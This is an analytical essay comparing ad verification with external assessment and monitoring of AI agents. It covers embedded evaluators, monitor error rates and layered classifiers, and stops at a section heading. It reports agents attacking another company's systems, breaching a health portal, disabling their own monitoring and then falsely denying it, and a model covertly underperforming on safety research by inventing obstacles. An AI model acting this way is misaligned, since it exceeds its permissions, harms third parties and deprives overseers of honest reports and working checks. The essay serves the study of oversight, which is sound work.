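The pilots check whether a conversation is a suitable place for an ad, not whether ChatGPT's answer is correct or what it does when it acts on a user's behalf. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to order four bags of flour, and the agent orders 40 and sends the card details to the wrong shop. A suitability check would still pass the conversation, because groceries are a suitable topic for an ad to appear beside.

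The ad system does make its own decisions, since a language model interprets the chat and places the ad. Testing it with invented conversations checks an AI system's behaviour, but only for one decision, with a limited set of outcomes that the tester can see on the screen. An agent's mistake may not appear in the conversation. To find the extra flour and the stray card details, a monitor would need the order and a record of where the agent sent the payment. If an agent works in someone's email or a company's files, those records could be even more private than the chats OpenAI is keeping from advertisers.

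## Who monitors deployed agents today

Outside organisations mostly check AI agents before the agents reach customers. Some test new models shortly before release. Since autumn 2026, a few have also worked inside AI companies as embedded assessors, studying how those companies train, use and supervise their models. Continuous monitoring, the job most like ad verification, means watching agents while they work for customers. The companies that make the agents and the businesses that use them do most of it.

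These activities find different problems. A test before release can show that a model is capable of deceiving a user, but not that it deceived a particular customer last week. An embedded assessor might discover that a company's own monitors cover only some of its agents. But to stop an agent from sending card details to the wrong shop, a person or program has to be watching the agent at that moment.

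### Testing before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023, and describes their work in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before GPT-5's release, outside teams tested how well it could carry out long tasks alone, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, and whether it would deceive people. One team was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Subject experts also tried the model on realistic biology tasks and scored how much it would help an expert like them, compared with a novice.

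Sometimes outsiders review OpenAI's methods instead of running their own tests. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment. Outside reviewers suggested changes to the method, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. The Media Rating Council (MRC) similarly audits an ad vendor's process rather than each verdict.

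Some testers get versions of a model without the usual safeguards. Some can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The chain of thought can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, even when its answers alone might not.

These testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, anything an unreleased model produces is confidential, so a tester who finds a problem before the release needs OpenAI's written permission to publish it. OpenAI offers to compensate all its testers with direct payment or free use of its models. Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results.

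Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models secretly work against the people they serve, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It looked for deception and sabotage, and compared the model with other recent models and with versions saved during training. Two months later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing only the final version is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that doesn't behave as its developers intended could do harm in that time. Testing the model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its agents, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models also increasingly recognise tests, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

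Apollo was trying to become an embedded assessor when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its main example is good. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was still developing the model behind them, so no test of the finished model could have caught the break-in.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it can't publish everything relevant to their safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company's solution is to show the information to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access".

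Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, though METR is there by invitation, without the legal authority that bank examiners have.

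METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

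The first major report after the announcement was much more heavily redacted than these terms suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had started the work in August, two months before the announcement, so an older agreement may have applied, but if the announced terms did apply, their "narrow" categories are wider than they sound.

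METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Readers can judge the part of this estimate based on benchmark scores, but not the part based on redacted evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

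Deeper access may lead to more redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot that assessed the risk from agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where noted, none of the additional information the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. A report on how quickly a company is improving its models contains more that its competitors would like to know.

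The arrangement does leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Advertisers have no equivalent of this review because the MRC keeps its audit findings confidential.

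METR's team was small, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

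Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

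### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Researchers who find security holes in software often agree to a similar delay, so that attackers don't learn of a hole before it is fixed.

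On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement, which says the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Each has a different job:

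| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models would secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
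| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

Goodfire's role is the least like an inspector's. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

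Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

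Transluce has the shortest engagement, six weeks starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and workspace. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI turned down and how that affected its conclusions.

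Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. That is a serious restriction, because a company may use its most capable model internally for some time before anyone outside can, and the public may not learn of anything alarming that Transluce finds in it. The full findings, including those about internal models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives fail to settle.

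Some safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and an employee who has to go through management may well not bother.

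OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It has already agreed with Transluce to a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. The terms are also better for outsiders than those of 2025, when testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything. It is harder to say whether such terms make an assessor independent.

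*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, so they are closer to inspections. GovAI also wants assessors to examine how companies monitor their internal agents and what those agents are allowed to do. This would be an important check, but it would not cover the agents that customers use.

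### Watching agents at work

AI companies do much of the continuous monitoring themselves. Software typically scans their models' conversations and actions and passes suspicious cases to staff. The companies have the best access to a model's reasoning, but they can't always see the results of its actions. A mistaken order, for example, may show up only in the customer's records.

The business that uses the agent can keep its own records, decide which actions need a person's approval, and buy monitoring software. Two of OpenAI's four assessors have products in this area. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how agents behave. Using such a tool on agents made by someone else would be similar to using an ad verification tag if the tool's maker or another outsider also looked at the results. If only the business's own staff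 see them, the business is doing the monitoring itself.

Few independent organisations seem to continuously monitor other companies' agents, and published error rates for that work are scarce. There seems to be no equivalent of the MRC to audit these organisations. A business choosing a monitor therefore can't easily find out how many harmful actions the monitor would miss, or how often it would interrupt an agent that was doing its job. The ad verification vendors have not provided this monitoring either, since their pilots with OpenAI concern which ChatGPT conversations are suitable for ads.

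METR tests monitors, which is the nearest thing to having an outsider measure the error rate of an AI company's own system. It recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another exercise, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. In its other OpenAI assessment, METR will also look for failures in the training run that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Tests like these can show what a monitor can catch, but someone still has to run the monitor every day and act on its alarms.

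A monitor hired by the customer would also miss some of the most serious cases, because an agent can harm a company that never bought it, even before the agent has any customers. The victim may then be the only outsider with a record of what happened.

### Agents that misbehaved in 2026

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). So the public usually heard about a case months after it happened. The 19 include only cases that somebody noticed and OpenAI decided to publish, so they don't show how many others its monitors missed.

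The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions there over a weekend, and that Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI was still testing the unreleased model involved. The group's account also suggests that OpenAI's staff had discovered the models trying to escape their confinement, and had to decide how soon to resume work with the same models after a partial fix. If so, OpenAI's monitoring gave some warning, but the response failed. The group criticizes OpenAI and campaigns for nonprofit control of the company, so its version of those decisions needs some caution.

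In other cases OpenAI seems not to have known what its agents were doing. Сизов links to two TechCrunch reports from September 2026. One, judging by its headline, is about a group of OpenAI agents that reached the open internet without the company's knowledge. The other is about agents that posted 53 user images online, also without OpenAI's knowledge. TechCrunch reported in October that Anthropic can't reliably control its agents and is cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. That is a sensible precaution if a monitor might be too slow, because an agent with no connection can't attack anyone else's website.

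In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI may have failed to notice the breach for most of the delay of about three months, or it may have noticed early and waited. If it waited, a deadline for telling victims would have helped Australia more than a better monitor. Most victims can't tell which happened unless the AI company publishes both the date of the breach and the date it first noticed it.

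On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a monitor is less reliable if the agent can change it. Someone outside the agent's reach has to check that the monitor is still running, because a stopped monitor raises no alarms, which can look like a sign that nothing is wrong.

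### Poor work that the monitors missed

The agents in these cases did something they should not have done. An agent can also fail its user by doing less than it could without saying so, which is much harder to see. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did this on some safety research.

OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

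The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these. The researchers would then at least have known that they needed to do the work another way. Instead they got poor results that they might have blamed on the task's difficulty. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

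The completion rates help explain why holding back is so hard to catch one task at a time. Suppose it accounts for the whole gap. Out of 100 graded items of safety work, the model leaves 90 incomplete, but it would have left 84 incomplete anyway, so only six of the 90 failures, or one in 15, are due to holding back. A monitor that flagged every failure would be wrong 14 times out of 15. To do better, it would have to find signs of holding back in the work itself, such as the model citing an obstacle that doesn't exist.

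Comparing many tasks at once is more promising, but it takes a lot of them. If an evaluator tests *n* items of each kind and the items are independent, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.16 × 0.84 / *n* + 0.10 × 0.90 / *n*) = √(0.2244 / *n*)

With 50 items of each kind, this is 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than the six-point gap. It takes about 250 of each kind to bring it down to three points, half the gap. In practice the number would be higher, because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

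OpenAI could run this comparison because it could write matched tasks that differed only in framing. Few customers have hundreds of such pairs, so a business that suspected its agent of holding back on one kind of work would probably have to ask the agent's maker or an outside tester to run the comparison.

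## Errors, volume and timing: how far the comparison with agents holds

Ad verification is cheap partly because a vendor can rate a page once and reuse the rating for every ad that might appear there. A vendor monitoring agents could reuse its ratings less often, because whether a command is harmful often depends on what the user asked for and whose files it affects. For example, uploading confidential code to an online repository is routine if the repository is private, but it leaks the code if the repository is public.

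A company can still settle some cases in advance. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. The classifier judges nearly everything else as it comes up. Advance ratings therefore work for an agent's routine actions, but not for the ones most likely to do damage.

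A run can contain hundreds of actions, so a small error rate per action can become a large one per run. In a test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. If a harmless run contained 200 such actions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block would be

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

A monitor could be right about 99.6% of harmless actions and still interrupt more than half of all harmless runs. A buyer comparing two monitors needs to know which of these rates each seller is quoting.

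Some monitors also get worse as sessions get longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, giving them a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their earlier scores did not predict the drop.

Judging each action from scratch costs more than looking up a rating. DoubleVerify charges about seven cents per thousand ads. An AI model priced at $10 per million output tokens would cost $1 per thousand verdicts if each verdict took 100 tokens, not counting the cost of reading the run. But an ad impression sells for a fraction of a cent, while an agent's run may replace an hour of someone's work, so a business can afford to spend far more on checking the run.

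### When harmful runs are rare

Suppose that agents complete a million runs and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It then flags 99 of the 100 harmful runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones:

99 / (99 + 9,999) = 99 / 10,098 ≈ 1%

Someone who investigates these alarms will find nothing wrong in about 99 of every 100. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a person's working year.

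Ad vendors have a milder version of this problem because bots are more common than harmful runs in this example. If one impression in 100 went to a bot, the same monitor's alarms would be right about half the time. A vendor also doesn't need to investigate each alarm. It can remove a thousand doubtful impressions from the count, and even if they were all genuine, the seller loses only a few dollars. The lesson from advertising about small error rates at high volume therefore applies even more strongly to agents.

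The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on three numbers. If *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate on the rest, then

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, uses this formula because most test sets contain a far larger share of bad runs than a business would see. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), for example, tested a failure detector on agents doing airline and retail tasks, and 87% of the runs were failures. At least 97% of the detector's alarms were correct. It caught 63% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, 25% of its alarms would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

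Attacks may be rarer still. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that had started following an attacker's instructions. One detector scored a hijacked run higher than a clean run 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, one alarm in 250 would be correct.

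Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% if the other runs were ordinary, but 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. Keyword blocklists similarly raise few false alarms on most websites but a great many on news sites. A business whose agents do unusual but legitimate work, such as testing its own security, should expect more false alarms than a seller's average suggests.

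### What a second check adds

One remedy is to send each alarm to a second monitor and act only if both agree. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it will confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. About half of the confirmed alarms are then correct, and the number of missed harmful runs rises from one to two.

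The second monitor helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain, and only 2% of alarms are correct.

A business could instead act when either monitor raises an alarm. That would catch nearly every harmful run if the two monitors' errors were independent, but it would roughly double the false alarms, to about 19,900.

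Anthropic's auto mode checks actions in two stages. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The second stage cuts wrong blocks from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it raises misses from 6.6% to 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is based on only 52 actions and could easily be several points off. The same model runs both stages, so a more careful look can remove many false alarms even without an independent second judge. At these rates, if one action in 10,000 were harmful, only about 2% of the final blocks would be correct.

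Actions that one monitor misses can be harder for a second to catch. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran several monitors on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

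The rules seem to help because they fail on different actions from the judges. Yang found no sign that the rules' errors were linked to the judges', but did not establish that they were independent. No attacker was trying to get past them, and developers had tuned the rules on some of the same actions. On a separate set, mostly about cloud computing and databases, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions. Adding rules for cloud services lowered their overall miss rate by about a fifth, but caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed. A second monitor has to be accurate as well as different from the first, and its own accuracy doesn't show how much it will add to the first.

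Adding more AI judges gives diminishing returns. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, were more likely to make the same mistakes. A business that buys the two best AI monitors may therefore get less protection than their separate scores suggest.

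### Damage that nobody can undo

An advertiser can in principle recover from a late verdict because the seller can still correct the bill, but an agent may have finished doing damage by the time a verdict arrives. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files.

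Checking afterwards, as ad vendors do, works only for actions that someone can reverse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can easily restore it. Deleting rows from a database that customers rely on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on preparation. Deleting a database can be a disaster, but it may be only a minor nuisance if there is a recent backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server, erasing months of work. Backups don't help with leaks, because a stranger who has read a record can't be made to forget it. A business can make more actions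 reversible by delaying permanent deletions or holding outgoing emails for a few minutes. The monitor can then check those actions afterwards, but it has to intervene before any action that can't be reversed.

The Media Rating Council's caution about blocking bots early doesn't apply to an agent's irreversible actions, because it depends on a vendor being able to remove the impressions later. OpenAI seems to be moving towards earlier intervention. AINews reports that the company plans to have the system that monitors its internal agents block high-risk actions before they run.

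A monitor that recognises a harmful run may still raise the alarm at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks broken into smaller steps. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions raised their first alarm during the period of harm in only 33% to 50% of harmful runs. A test that recorded only whether each run was flagged would not reveal these timing errors.

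### The cost of stopping an agent wrongly

Early blocking can also disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic says that in auto mode, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the agent learns why the classifier refused and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, the program ends. That could waste a night's work, or leave a company's records half moved from one system to another.

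The cost of a wrong stop determines whether a business can live with so many false alarms. Suppose that a harmful run costs $20,000 and stopping a harmless one costs $5. Stopping makes sense whenever the chance of harm exceeds

$5 / $20,000 = 1 / 4,000

In the example of a million runs, about one alarm in 100 is correct. The business should stop on every alarm, because it would lose $50,000 on wrong stops and prevent nearly $2 million of harm. But if each wrong stop cost $500, wrong stops would cost about $5 million in total, far more than the harm prevented. At that cost, stopping on every alarm would be worthwhile only if at least one alarm in 40 were correct.

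Advertisers keep their ads off news pages on very weak suspicion because they lose little by skipping a page. Similarly, a business can use a stricter monitor if it limits the disruption from wrongly stopping an agent, for instance by letting the agent try another way. A stricter monitor is impractical if every alarm goes to an engineer.

### Who decides that an action was harmful

Advertisers with different settings can reasonably disagree about whether an earthquake report is suitable, but users of agents often don't state their settings at all. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions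 that went outside the permitted scope, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones.

However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it tried to delete a colleague's files as well. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't said so. The checker wasn't given this rule either, so it is hard to fault it for missing the violation.

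When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Wrong blocks also fell, to 3% or less. The agents then repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action.

Using a stronger model did not have the same effect. Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with a stronger model, compared with 77 with its usual one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a final verdict, which the software treats as a block. With that model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

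Yang, Zhou and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks and took the added rules from the answer key. Real users would write less complete rules, so their gains would probably be smaller. But for both agents and ads, a customer has to tell the monitor what is allowed before anyone can fairly measure its errors.

People disagree even when they apply the same rules. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether agents had respected the safety limits in 160 runs, and agreed on 80% of them. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, matched an individual person's verdict almost as often, 78% of the time, but it disagreed with both people in 15% of the runs on which they agreed. In *PreAct-Bench*, people rated agents' behaviour on a scale from 0 to 5. Their agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.469, which is within the range that pairs of ad vendors reached on news articles.

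A published benchmark can include such disagreements. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) used a set of 1,476 agent runs that comes with strict and lenient human labels, which differ for about 10% of the runs. A bank could test a monitor against the strict labels, while a hobbyist could use the lenient ones.

Some mistakes are clear under any reasonable policy. The monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* also flagged agents that had refused to do something harmful, much as keyword blocklists keep ads off news reports about crime.

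### Planted cases

Testers can plant harmful actions among ordinary ones, much as Adalytics used known bots. In one experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what seemed to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

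The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, people caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, so a tired human reviewer adds little protection.

This also affects how to score a monitor that refers difficult cases to a person. One of the AI judges that Yang tested referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The lower figure is fair only if someone reads the referrals carefully.

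Planted cases give a miss rate only for the kind of case the tester planted. Claude Code's auto mode has had very different results in different tests, although some of the difference may come from changes to the classifier between them:

| Actions in the test | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks from Apollo Research, after fixes | Not given | 7% |
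| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Actions outside the scope of a vague request | 24 | 54% |

Auto mode did best on invented attacks and worst when it had to work out what the user had permitted. A seller or a critic could therefore quote an accurate figure from whichever row suited them. Apollo usefully guarded against tuning to the test by giving Anthropic some successful attacks to learn from and withholding others. After Anthropic's improvements, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

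Real cases of misbehaviour can serve as tests too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked a monitor against examples of cheating that its staff had found by hand, to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because some cheating may have escaped both the monitor and the staff.

### Several monitors on the same records

Researchers can also run several monitors on the same records, as the study of ad vendors' news ratings did. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave three safety classifiers thousands of answers that AI models had written to harmful questions. The rates were similar overall, with Meta's LlamaGuard flagging 14% of the answers, Google's ShieldGemma 17% and the Allen Institute's WildGuard 20%. But on questions about financial crime, LlamaGuard flagged 17.2%, ShieldGemma 0.8% and WildGuard 23.0%.

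ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, but not fraud or financial crime. Ad vendors' ratings of news articles also conflicted partly because their categories didn't cover the same things. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. A business that used only ShieldGemma could easily mistake the lack of fraud warnings for a lack of fraud.

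The same method also gives error rates when the correct answers are known. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 3,010 samples, pairing each harmful sample with a harmless version. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Asking monitors to quote evidence helped them catch overt safety violations but also led them to flag more harmless work.

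Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour helped it mainly to detect that kind. After the researchers trained a small model to spot insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero. But it missed 86% of coding samples in which a model had exploited a flaw in the task to appear successful. A useful report on a monitor therefore gives misses and false alarms for each kind of behaviour, including some that the monitor's developers never trained it on.

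Error rates can also change because an agent may respond to being watched, as the owners of junk websites do. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could weaken as systems become more capable. Planting test cases where the agent can't notice them can limit its response. In the experiment with paid testers, for example, the software changed only the text that the testers saw, so the agent had nothing to react to.

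## Payment, access and independence: how far the comparison with agents holds

Planted cases can show how often a monitor is wrong, but they don't give it a reason to report honestly. Whether it has one depends largely on who hires it. Advertisers mostly pay vendors to check pages they don't own, so a vendor that rates a page unsafe disappoints the publisher, which usually isn't its customer. AI companies mostly choose their own assessors and pay some of them, so an assessor has to report bad news to the company that decides whether to invite it back. METR takes no payment, but it still needs a company's permission for access.

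The AI companies' arrangement is worse for detecting wrongdoing by the company under examination, while the advertisers' arrangement is worse for people whom the monitor wrongly accuses, because the customer doesn't bear their losses. The advertisers' arrangement also doesn't guarantee candour, since an agency that planned a campaign may prefer a report that finds nothing wrong with it, and a manager who brought in an AI agent may want the same kind of report on the agent.

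Credit ratings offer some evidence that payment matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

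### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

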